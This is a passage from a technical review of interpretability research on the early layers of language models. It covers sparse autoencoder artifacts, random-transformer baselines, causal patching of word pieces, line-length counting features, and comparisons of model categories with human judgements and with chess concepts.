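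The sparsity penalty can produce this by itself. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction w, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is then s + w. The autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

| Method | Active features | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | s with activation 1, w with activation 1 | 2 |
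| Absorption | (s + w)/√2 with activation √2 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption has a lower penalty. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay inactive for "short". Detecting weights of s − w achieve this, because the feature's activation is (s − w) · s = 1 for an ordinary S word and (s − w) · (s + w) = 0 for "short". Training a TopK autoencoder similarly favors absorption, because absorption frees one of the k places for another feature.

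In this example the exceptions come from the autoencoder and not from the model's category, since s is fully present in the activation for "short". Something similar probably happened in Gemma, because Chanin's team used linear probes to read the first letter from the activations of words that the feature missed. Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe can memorize individual words, so this doesn't prove that the model treats "short" like other S words. But absorption can create a gap in the feature even when the model's category has none, so a gap in the feature is weak evidence of a gap in the category.

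The problem could affect any broad category that contains words with their own features. For example, a feature for past-tense verbs might miss "said" and "was", and a feature for plural nouns might miss "people". A researcher who compared these features with grammatical categories would find gaps that look arbitrary and might conclude that the model's representation of the past tense differs from our concept of it. Early layers seem especially vulnerable because single-word features are common there and the identity of each word is easy to read.

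Absorption can also make an early layer look more human than it is. If an agent sees that a feature misses "said", it can narrow its description of the feature to exclude such exceptions. To learn whether the model has the general category, researchers would need to test the feature on a full list of past-tense verbs, then check whether a probe or the model's own behaviour distinguishes the verbs it misses from the others.

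### Readable features from random transformers

Sparse autoencoders can find readable features even in an untrained transformer. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions with random weights. The study trained autoencoders at every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest, then used Llama-3.1-70B to describe 100 features from each autoencoder.

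The researchers scored descriptions with a test called fuzzing. A language model is given texts in which some tokens are marked, and uses the description to predict whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap. Only a control stays near 0.5. It used trained weights but replaced the embedding of each occurrence of a word with fresh random numbers.

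The control suggests why the random transformers did so well. A transformer with random weights gives "the" the same meaningless embedding every time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "the", and a language model can describe that feature perfectly. In the control, two occurrences of "the" have nothing in common at the input, so the autoencoder has no such direction to find. A high score can therefore result simply from texts repeating the same words.

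Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If a share p_t of the total activation falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t.

A feature's entropy is 0 if it is active only on "the" and 3 bits if it is equally active on eight kinship words. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the random models it was generally lower, and features did not become more complex in later layers. The difference between trained and random transformers should therefore be smallest in early layers, where trained models also have many features for single tokens.

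Given this result, we can't argue that early layers contain human categories just because the features there get high scores. Andrylie and colleagues report median accuracies of 0.75 and 0.76 for their language-specific features and compare them with 0.5, the accuracy of guessing. The results from random transformers suggest that 0.5 is too low a baseline. A fair baseline would come from running the same selection and tests on a version of Llama with random weights.

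The control doesn't show that trained models lack human categories, and Heap's team states that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones. Bricken's team had found a clear difference in scores between trained and random one-layer models. In Heap's results, random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as models grew.

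In a random transformer whose embeddings are also random, "aunt" is no closer to "uncle" than to "gearbox". A feature that is active on all the common kinship words, in sentences that have little else in common, would therefore be hard to explain without learning. Features for single words or shared tokens are much weaker evidence of learning. The "Mswati" and "Swaziland" feature is somewhere in between, because the two words often appear in the same sentence and even random attention passes some information between neighbouring words.

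In one of Heap's random models, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized everything else. This model is a fair control for what the later layers contribute. But trained embeddings already contain a good deal of grammar, so the version with random embeddings is the better comparison for a claim about early layers, which include the embeddings.

### Common tokens and changing dictionaries

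Dooms and Wilhelm traced many simple features to an imbalance in the training text. A few common tokens and short sequences make up much of any text, so an autoencoder reduces its loss fastest by learning to reconstruct those. To address this, their "tokenized" autoencoder looks up a separate vector for each token and adds it to the reconstruction. The features then only have to account for what differs from the token's usual activation.

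This matters for inventories of early-layer features because an ordinary autoencoder has to represent both which token is present and what the model has computed about it. A list full of punctuation and function words may mostly reflect token identity. A tokenized autoencoder at layer 2 would give a better idea of the categories that the first layers add. The token features aren't false, since the model does need to represent the current token, but they don't show that it groups different words together.

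An autoencoder's training task can change which features it finds, even in the same model. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on layer 21 of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Some reconstructed the activations of single tokens, and others reconstructed the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. The researchers sampled 1,000 features from each and counted those with a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. With one standard token-level method, 17.2% of the features qualified, compared with 34.8% when training used averages.

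Layer 21 is well beyond the early layers, so the percentages don't apply to them. But the comparison shows that a finding of "mostly surface features" can result from the autoencoder's training task as much as from the layer itself. If early layers contain lexical fields that help represent the topic of a passage, autoencoders trained on single tokens may miss some of them.

The features an autoencoder learns also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK autoencoders were less stable than those trained with the older penalty on total activation.

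A statement such as "80% of the features in layer 0 match a human category" would therefore describe a particular dictionary, and another training run might give a different figure. Researchers also choose the number of features, as they chose the number of clusters in the BERT studies. In a small dictionary, all the colour words might share one feature, while a larger dictionary could have separate features for "red" and "blue".

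A single feature that nobody can interpret might well be an accident of one training run, whereas the thousands of features for commas and suffixes found in several models and languages are unlikely to be. This makes claims about alien categories less secure than claims about human ones. Before treating an uninterpretable feature as a category of the model's own, researchers should check whether a second run finds it too.

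However, features that appear in only one run may still be real. If a layer represents a million properties and a dictionary has room for 131,000, two runs can find different properties that the layer does represent. Bricken's team also found similar features in different models, which they took as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. Paulo and Belrose conclude more cautiously that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

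### What autoencoders leave out

No autoencoder reconstructs activations perfectly. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation list and the sums run over many tokens. An autoencoder that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

A score of 0.90 means that 10% of the squared distance is missing. The typical error is therefore √0.10, or about 32%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average. The missing part could contain many more categories.

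Researchers also check how much worse the model's predictions become when they replace its activations with the reconstructions. They often compare this with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros, which is an easy standard to beat. If the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstructions and 11.0 with zeros, the reconstructions cause only 2.5% as much damage as the zeros. Yet a rise of 0.2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 18%, so the reconstructions leave out something the model was using.

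Some of the residue may be noise, and some may be familiar categories that the autoencoder handled badly. The penalty on activity removes weak properties, as the earlier calculation showed, and training also favours common ones. Heap's team trained its main autoencoders on 100 million tokens, so a property that occurs on one token in a million would appear about 100 times, while commas would appear millions of times. An autoencoder with a limited number of features reduces its error far more by adding another feature for commas than by adding one for the rare property.

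The dictionary could therefore miss an unfamiliar category that the model uses if that category is rare or weak. It could also miss one that doesn't correspond to a single direction, since the autoencoder can only add up directions.

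## Causal experiments: what early layers do with their categories

Suppose researchers find a feature in layer 2 that is active on plural nouns and nothing else. Later layers might use it to choose between "is" and "are", or nothing in the model might depend on it. Probes, clusters and autoencoders can't distinguish these cases, because they only analyze activations. To find out whether the model uses a category, researchers have to change the activations as the model runs and see whether its predictions change.

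### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation removes part of a computation, usually by setting an activation or a component's output to zero. If the model starts writing "the dogs is" after researchers ablate a plural feature, it was probably using that feature.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, replace one activation in the second run with the corresponding activation from the first, and let the second run finish. If copying the plural feature from "dogs" into a run on "dog" makes "are" more likely than "is", the feature carries grammatical number and later layers use it.

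Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a blunt form of ablation in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted whole layers, and also swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and changes to the middle layers did especially little damage. But deleting or swapping the first layer left every model with almost no preference between possible next tokens.

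This shows that models depend on their first layer, but not that they depend on any particular category in it. Deleting a layer removes everything it does at once. It also gives the next layer input unlike any it received in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the missing information.

### How word pieces become a word

Lad and colleagues hypothesize that inference has four stages. The first is detokenization, in which the model combines pieces of words and names into representations of the whole. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) reports the most precise test so far, mainly on Llama-2-7B. Busigin and Pinter number the model's 32 layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second layer.

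In one experiment, researchers took words that have their own token, such as "poor", and forced the model to read them in two pieces, such as "po" and "or". They then measured the cosine similarity at layer 30 between the activations at the second piece and those for the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". For the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

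"Po|or" and "err|or" end in the same piece, so any difference at the second position must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied layer 1's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. The activations at layer 30 then moved towards "poor", even though the input was still "error".

Over 6,409 such pairs, the average similarity to the source word was about 0.43 without a patch and 0.95 in the source word's own run. The patch raised it to about 0.71, closing 53% of the gap. For ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", a comparable patch closed only 6.2% of the gap, so the effect is mostly specific to joining pieces of words.

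Other pairs, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", share their first piece. For these pairs, the attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching layer 1's feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the first piece to the second, and the feed-forward block combines the two.

Kaplan and colleagues had proposed that the feed-forward blocks store whole words and retrieve them. To test this, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the feed-forward outputs that pointed to the whole word. The share of words they could recover from the activations fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. Some of this drop is built into the test, since they removed the vectors that point to the word and then looked for one that does.

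Their test with capital cities avoids this problem because it measures the model's answers. Llama-2-7B named the correct capital 88% of the time when country names were split in two. Accuracy fell to 74% after the researchers removed random feed-forward outputs and to 41% after they removed those that pointed to the country. So the model uses the outputs that point to the country, though removing any outputs lowers accuracy somewhat.

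Busigin and Pinter reject the idea of a stored word list, but their experiment doesn't rule one out. They multiplied layer 1's feed-forward output by factors from 0 to 4 and found that similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden jump. But they scaled the block's output, and adding half of a stored vector for "poor" would also have moved the activations part of the way towards "poor". A better test would gradually change the block's input and check whether its output jumps.

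How closely the early layers resemble a human vocabulary depends on which account is right. If the block performs a lookup, the model has something like a list of words. If it instead blends its inputs continuously, whole words are only the most familiar results of a process that can also produce intermediate ones.

The two-step process appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but its depth varied. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, closed 80% of the gap within one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text needed five to ten. GPT-2 XL is one of these, and if it follows the same pattern, the neurons in its layers 0 and 1, which Pichat's team described as alien, work on tokens that the model has not yet finished joining. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization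 in Language Models* (2025) examines the weights without running the model. According to Busigin and Pinter, it finds structure in GPT-2's first-layer attention that supports detokenization.

The joining process doesn't always work best on the divisions a linguist would make. "Advance|d" separates the verb from its ending, while "ad|vanced" splits it arbitrarily. Yet the model treated "ad|vanced" almost like the intact word and predicted continuations such as "technology". After "advance|d" it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet". This is only one example, but it suggests that the last piece has to identify the word clearly, whether or not the split follows its grammar.

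### Units that go beyond dictionary words

If the model joins "po" and "or", it might also join tokens into units that no dictionary lists. Feucht and colleagues looked for such units using token erasure, the drop in how well probes can recover individual tokens after the model has combined them. They scored every sequence of tokens in a text by how much harder its tokens became to recover between layers 1 and 9 of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers. They lowered the score if tokens outside the sequence also became harder to recover.

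On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences recovered from Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8B. The others included familiar phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". One of the highest-scoring sequences from Llama-2-7B was a row of 72 equals signs.

These results don't justify counting the remainder as alien units. The method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the texts, which are the units we would most expect it to find, and Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent way to tell a real unit from an error. The evidence for erasure also comes only from probes, so it doesn't show whether later layers treat the sequence as one unit.

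Busigin and Pinter's method can't easily fill this gap, because it compares a split word with a single token for the same word. No such token exists for "thank you for your understanding", or for rare words that the tokenizer always splits.

### Features that count characters

Some early categories track the length of the current line of text rather than what a word means or how it is built. E-mails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed maximum line width, so a model needs the current line's length to predict the next line break, although its input contains no character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop. The word doesn't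 fit, so the model predicts a line break.

In layers 1 and 2 of the model, whose total depth Anthropic has not published, the researchers found ten features that respond to the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next from roughly 45 to 65, so both are active at 50. Features that respond to higher counts have wider ranges.

These features are pieces of a single curve. When the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. A linear probe alone would not have revealed this curve, because it predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985) even though the averages don't lie along a straight line.

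A simplified version with a circle shows why a curve is useful. Place each count i at an angle of 2.4i degrees, so that 150 counts go once around:

v(i) = (cos 2.4i°, sin 2.4i°).

If the model represents the line width k in the same way, the dot product of the two vectors is cos(2.4°(i − k)), which is largest when the line is full. That would be too late for a warning. But an attention head can rotate the count forward by eight steps first, which gives

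cos(2.4°(i + 8 − k)).

For a width of 50, this equals 1 at 42 characters and about 0.60 at 20 characters, so the head responds most strongly when eight characters remain. The same rotation works for any line width, which wouldn't be possible if the counts lay along a straight line.

Haiku has several of these heads with different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of the space left. Its curve needs more than two dimensions because neighbouring counts on a simple circle are too close together, with a cosine of 0.999.

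Attention heads in the first two layers compute the count. Each of the main heads in layer 0 responds to the number of tokens since the last line break, counts each token as about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The result is approximate, and probes that read it after layer 1 are typically off by about five characters.

The researchers tested this account by changing the model's activations. When they zeroed the part of one early layer's activations that holds the count, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and changed little elsewhere. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

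Another test used "@@", which in records of code changes can mark where the line count should restart. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mainly associated with code.

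"Characters since the last line break" is therefore a good description, but for some heads the rule seems closer to "characters since the last sign that a line has started". The difference would hardly ever show up in examples of ordinary text.

The category is easy to state, and people judge the same thing by eye when they run out of room on a birthday card. But no list of word classes includes it, and it groups words of any class, such as "the" and "aluminum", whenever they end at the same point in a line.

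Gurnee and colleagues first studied the mechanism with probes and patching, but made little progress. They didn't yet know that the model kept the line width separate from the current count, or that they would find the width only at line breaks. Sparse features gave them a starting point, but dozens of these features were vaguely about line breaks, and they couldn't tell them apart by looking at examples. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on text with controlled line lengths.

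*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the analysis with publicly available models. It also finds features that peak at particular positions in a line, but automatic descriptions of these features often miss their role in counting. A feature that looks like vague formatting noise can have an exact function, so the uninterpreted features and clusters from earlier layers call for care.

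### Addition on a circle

Rotation also appears in much simpler networks. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock, and found that the networks had learned to use trigonometric features.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4. To compute this by rotation, give each hour an angle of 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°. The network can combine their sines and cosines using a school formula:

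cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
= 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × (−0.5)
= −0.5.

The matching formula for the sine gives 0.866. The only angle with this sine and cosine is 120°, which is 4 o'clock. No separate step is needed to return to zero after a full turn, because 480° and 120° are the same direction.

To choose an answer, the network can give each candidate c a score of cos(30°(a + b − c)). The correct answer scores 1, but the hours on either side score 0.866, so the margin is narrow. Using several frequencies widens it. For example, adding a second circle, in which each hour is worth 150° instead of 30°, raises the correct answer's score to 2, while no other hour scores more than 1.

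Suppose we looked at a single feature, cos(150°n), without knowing any of this. It is strongest for 0, then for 5 and 7, then for 2 and 10. That list looks as arbitrary as "Library", "kinderg" and "menu". Only the mechanism explains why these numbers belong together, though a musician might recognize the pattern sooner. If the numbers are semitones above C, they are C, F, G, D and B flat, which are neighbours on the circle of fifths.

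A network trained only to add is very different from a language model that sorts words, but Gurnee and colleagues cite work that found periodic representations of numbers in full-size language models too. These cases make an odd list of words or numbers weaker evidence that people cannot understand the category behind it. They also show that collecting more items for the list may not be enough to explain the category, since the explanation can depend on what the network computes.

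### Layers before verbalizable content

A model might also have early representations that it cannot put into words itself. The 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* investigates where such words become available, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It numbers the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.

The study introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations would affect the model's output now and later in the text, and average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. To read an activation list h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce.

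These words are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The number of word directions active beyond chance is near zero there and rises to about 25 in the middle layers. The researchers place the meaningful content between layers 38 and 92, on a scale where the early layers end at layer 25.

The researchers acknowledge that the method could simply fail in early layers, so they ran a test that doesn't rely on it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, the activations stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

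This supports the idea that something changes at that depth, but the early layers still have some nameable content. When the input was a single country rather than a mixture, its name began to appear in the lens after only a few layers. A smooth response to a mixture is also unsurprising, since the researchers gave the model an embedding partway between two real ones.

The lens detects concepts that the model is disposed to put into its output, which differ from the concepts people can describe. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage whose next word should be an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When the researchers instead asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared while the model was reading the same passage. A test with the past tense gave a similar result. The model was therefore using familiar human categories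 without representing their names in a form the lens could detect.

The study also reports that features outside the verbalizable set are mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping. Character counts fit this pattern. Haiku's early layers track them, which doesn't require a number word. But when the researchers asked models to silently count the characters in a 40-character line, "forty" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. The same quantity can evidently support a computation in one layer and become available as a word in another. The lack of verbalizable content in early layers is therefore poor evidence that their categories can't be put into words.

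### What an intervention can settle

Patching and ablation can show that a model uses a representation, and they can correct a description even when it fits every ordinary example, as the "@@" test did. An ablation that has little effect is less informative, because models often have backups. When Busigin and Pinter disrupted the middle pieces of five-piece words all at once, the damage was 1.6 times the sum of the damage from disrupting each piece alone. The other pieces had partly compensated when only one was disrupted. An early category could therefore seem useless in an ablation because the same information also travels by another route.

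If an intervention changes both a word's form and its grammatical class, researchers can't tell which change caused the effect. For example, patching activations from "walked" into a run on "walk" changes both the spelling and the tense. Researchers would need to compare the effect of that patch with the effects of patches from "went", which is past tense but has no "-ed", and "naked", which ends in "-ed" but isn't a past-tense verb.

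Most word categories in early layers still need tests of this kind. For the kinship cluster in BERT, researchers could take what the activations of "aunt" and "uncle" have in common, add it to the activation of an unrelated noun, and check whether the model starts to predict words that fit a relative. Adding a random vector of the same size as a control would show how much of the change comes from simply disturbing the model.

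The same approach could help with neuron 113 in GPT-2 XL, which responds to tobacco, sweet foods and European countries. Researchers could ablate it in texts about each subject and compare how the predictions change. If the model gets worse at predicting smoking words in one text and place names in another, the neuron is probably a mixture. If the predictions change in the same way in all three, later layers use the neuron for something the three subjects have in common, which researchers would still have to identify.

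## Comparison with human judgements and with chess and image transformers

Causal experiments don't show whether people would sort words the way a model does. Psychologists can measure how people sort things without giving them a list of classes, by asking how similar a horse is to a cow or how typical a robin is of birds. Researchers can compute similarity and typicality from a model's activations and check whether they match people's ratings.

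### Correlating two sets of similarities

An invented example uses the nouns "horse", "cow", "tractor" and "bus", which form six pairs. People rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and we calculate the cosine between the model's activations for the two words.

| Pair | Human rating | Human rank | Model cosine | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse, cow | 8 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| tractor, bus | 7 | 2 | 0.48 | 3 |
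| cow, tractor | 4 | 3 | 0.51 | 2 |
| horse, tractor | 3 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |
| horse, bus | 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 6 |
| cow, bus | 1 | 6 | 0.35 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the pairs. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.89.

A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. This measure avoids a weak point of the studies of GPT-2 XL's neurons, which required deciding whether a cosine of 0.48 is high. However, a single number doesn't show where the two orders differ. For example, we couldn't tell from the 0.89 that this model places "tractor" closer to "cow" than to "bus", perhaps because cows and tractors both appear in texts about farms.

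The method only works for items that people can rate. They can compare a horse with a cow, but they can hardly compare "ort" with "appiness". A study of this kind could find that a model relates ordinary nouns differently than people do, but it would miss a category made of word fragments or positions in a line.

Vulić and colleagues used this method and found that the lower half of BERT matches human ratings better than the upper half. Two more recent studies cover larger models but separate the early layers less well.

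### Neurons that single out a concept

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertLens*, compare human judgements with sets of neurons. A neuron is an "expert" for "cat" if its activations are good at separating sentences about cats from other sentences. The researchers had language models write the sentences, then looked for experts in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. If A and B are the sets of experts for two concepts, the similarity of the concepts is

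J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

For example, if "cat" has 300 experts, "dog" has 250 and they share 110, then J = 110/440 = 0.25. The researchers correlated these values with human ratings of word pairs. They report that expert overlap matches human judgements about as well as people match each other, and better than word embeddings, sentence embeddings or sparse autoencoder features do.

How impressive this is depends on whether "as well as people match each other" means as well as one person matches another, or as well as one person matches the group average. If two people's judgements typically correlate at 0.70, one person's judgements will correlate at about 0.84 with the average of a large group, because averaging removes personal quirks. A model that scores 0.70 against the group average meets the first standard but not the second.

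Some of the agreement with human ratings could also come from vocabulary that the sentences share. Texts about cats and texts about dogs both mention fur, food and vets, so a neuron that responds to any of these could be an expert for both animals. The results were stable across datasets, but a useful control would be to check how well shared vocabulary alone predicts the ratings.

The comparison with people pools neurons from the whole network, so it gives no separate result for early layers. The location of the experts gives only a hint about those layers. With a lenient threshold, the number of experts in the feed-forward blocks generally rises with depth, but with a strict threshold there are more in earlier layers. Early neurons that respond to a single token could explain this, since the writing instructions required the sentences to include the concept's name. A neuron that is active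 only at "cat" would then be a nearly perfect expert for cats, but it wouldn't make cats any more similar to dogs.

The same experiments tested ten general words, such as "vehicle", with four examples of each. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the overlap between a general word's experts and those of its examples ranged from 15% for occupations to 84% for vehicles, compared with at most about 10% for randomly chosen examples. So the model's neurons reflect some of the human hierarchy.

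### Broad categories without typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares human judgements with more than 40 models, most of them language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The judgements come from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people judged how well items such as "robin" or "chair" fitted categories such as "bird" or "furniture". The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

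The first test checks whether models draw the same boundaries between categories. The researchers cluster the items with k-means, using as many clusters as there are human categories, and calculate the adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

Here I is the information that an item's cluster gives about its human category, E is what random clusters of the same sizes would give on average, and H is the average entropy of the two groupings. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

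AMI is a stricter test than the 90% rule from the BERT studies. With the eight kinship and water words from earlier, a network that separates "aunt, aunts" from "uncle, uncles" passes the 90% rule perfectly but has an AMI of only 0.74. A network that sorts the same words into singulars and plurals has an AMI of −0.13, slightly worse than chance, although grammatical number is also a human category.

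Across the models, AMI averaged about 0.45 at the embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer, usually in the middle or later part of the network. BERT-large, with 24 layers and 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which equalled or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, nearly matched the best layers of modern models. Most of the agreement is therefore already present in the embeddings, before the first layer, and fairly simple statistics about which words occur together are enough to produce it.

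Shani and colleagues measured every layer but summarize the results for the embeddings, the average over all layers, and the best layer. They don't give a figure for the first quarter of the layers, so the embeddings are the only early stage we can compare.

The second test measures whether models capture typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so in a model that captures this, "robin" should have a higher cosine with "bird" than "penguin" does. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT's embeddings but below 0.15 for most models that predict text from left to right, such as Llama and Qwen. It was weaker still at the later layers with the best AMI, which match human category boundaries better than the embeddings do.

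Splitting words into tokens might explain some of the low correlations. The researchers average the pieces of each item, and Llama's tokenizer produces 2.19 pieces per item, compared with 1.65 for BERT's. But Google's Gemma models also average 1.65 pieces per item and still have low correlations, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

The category names may be a bigger problem. In the *ExpertLens* experiments, "vehicle" shared fewer experts with "motorcycle" and "bicycle" than those two shared with each other. If the word "bird" is also far from the names of individual birds, its position is a poor guide to the centre of the category. "Robin" could be close to the average of all birds, as people would expect, without being especially close to "bird". A fairer test would use that average instead of the category name. It might also help explain why Fedzechkina and colleagues found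 close agreement with people while Shani's team found little, although the two teams also used different models and methods.

### Are human categories less efficient?

Shani's team makes a stronger claim about the difference between people and models, which is that models compress information more efficiently. They score a grouping of N items by

L = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c + D,

where n_c is the number of items in cluster c, and D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. Lower scores are better. The model's clusters had lower scores than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

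A small example shows why this result was likely from the start. Suppose a model places animals on a line from flying to swimming, with robin at 0, bat at 1, penguin at 5 and seal at 6.

| Grouping | Bits for cluster sizes | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means: robin, bat / penguin, seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Human: robin, penguin / bat, seal | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |

K-means picks groups to minimize D in the model's own space, which people didn't use when they grouped these animals into birds and mammals. The human grouping therefore scores worse even if it is more useful. A control would be to apply k-means to human similarity ratings. If those clusters also score better than the human categories, the difference in efficiency comes from k-means and doesn't distinguish models from people.

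### Chess concepts in a chess network

Chess has well-defined human concepts that are unrelated to spelling or grammar. One is the knight outpost, a protected square from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six such concepts in an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters. The model plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves.

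The researchers trained three kinds of probe on activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, using positions that experts had labelled. Only layer 2 is in the first quarter of the network, though layer 5 is just outside it. For well-defined concepts, the best probe reached about 80% to 85% accuracy in layers 2 to 5, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. The researchers conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do and that later ones drift towards "alien representations".

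They trained the probes only on standard chess, then tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game. Knowledge of standard openings is useless there, but the strategic concepts still apply. The table gives the results in per cent for the most accurate of the three probes.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 11.1 |
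| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 8.8 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 11.2 |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 6.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 7.1 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 4.3 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10% to 20% and take it as evidence that the model memorizes patterns. Across the three probes, though, the drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 points, and only four of the 18 drops reach ten points. The Chess960 data contain 40 positions per concept. In a test with 40 positions that have the concept and 40 that don't, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about five points, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

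The probe can also cause a drop. A probe trained on ordinary chess may rely on features that accompany knight outposts only in ordinary openings, even if the network represents outposts well in both games. Training probes only on Chess960 doesn't settle this, because 40 examples are very few for a probe with 1,024 inputs.

The 85% may sound more impressive than it is. The most accurate probe learns to score positions with the concept higher than positions without it. If its accuracy is the share of pairs, one position of each kind, that it puts in the right order, its task is easier than classifying positions one at a time. When the scores for the two kinds of position have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a classifier that is right 77% of the time would put about 85% of pairs in the right order. The gap is similar for advancing the f, g or h pawns, where this probe scored 84.6%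 and the logistic regression probe scored 77.2%.

More importantly, the probes might succeed even if the network has no concepts. The researchers record activations while the network evaluates its chosen move, which is part of the input. If that move takes a pawn from g2 to g4, a probe can predict "advancing the f, g or h pawns" from the move alone. The accuracies fit this explanation, since they are highest for the four concepts that involve moving pawns or knights, and lowest for open lines and centre control, which many kinds of move can serve.

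If so, accuracy may fall with depth because the move becomes harder to decode, much as a word's identity does in language models. The later layers could retain less information about the input without having developed alien concepts. Researchers could test this by training the same probes on the raw board and move, and on an untrained copy of the network, but the study reports neither comparison.

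### Concepts in image transformers

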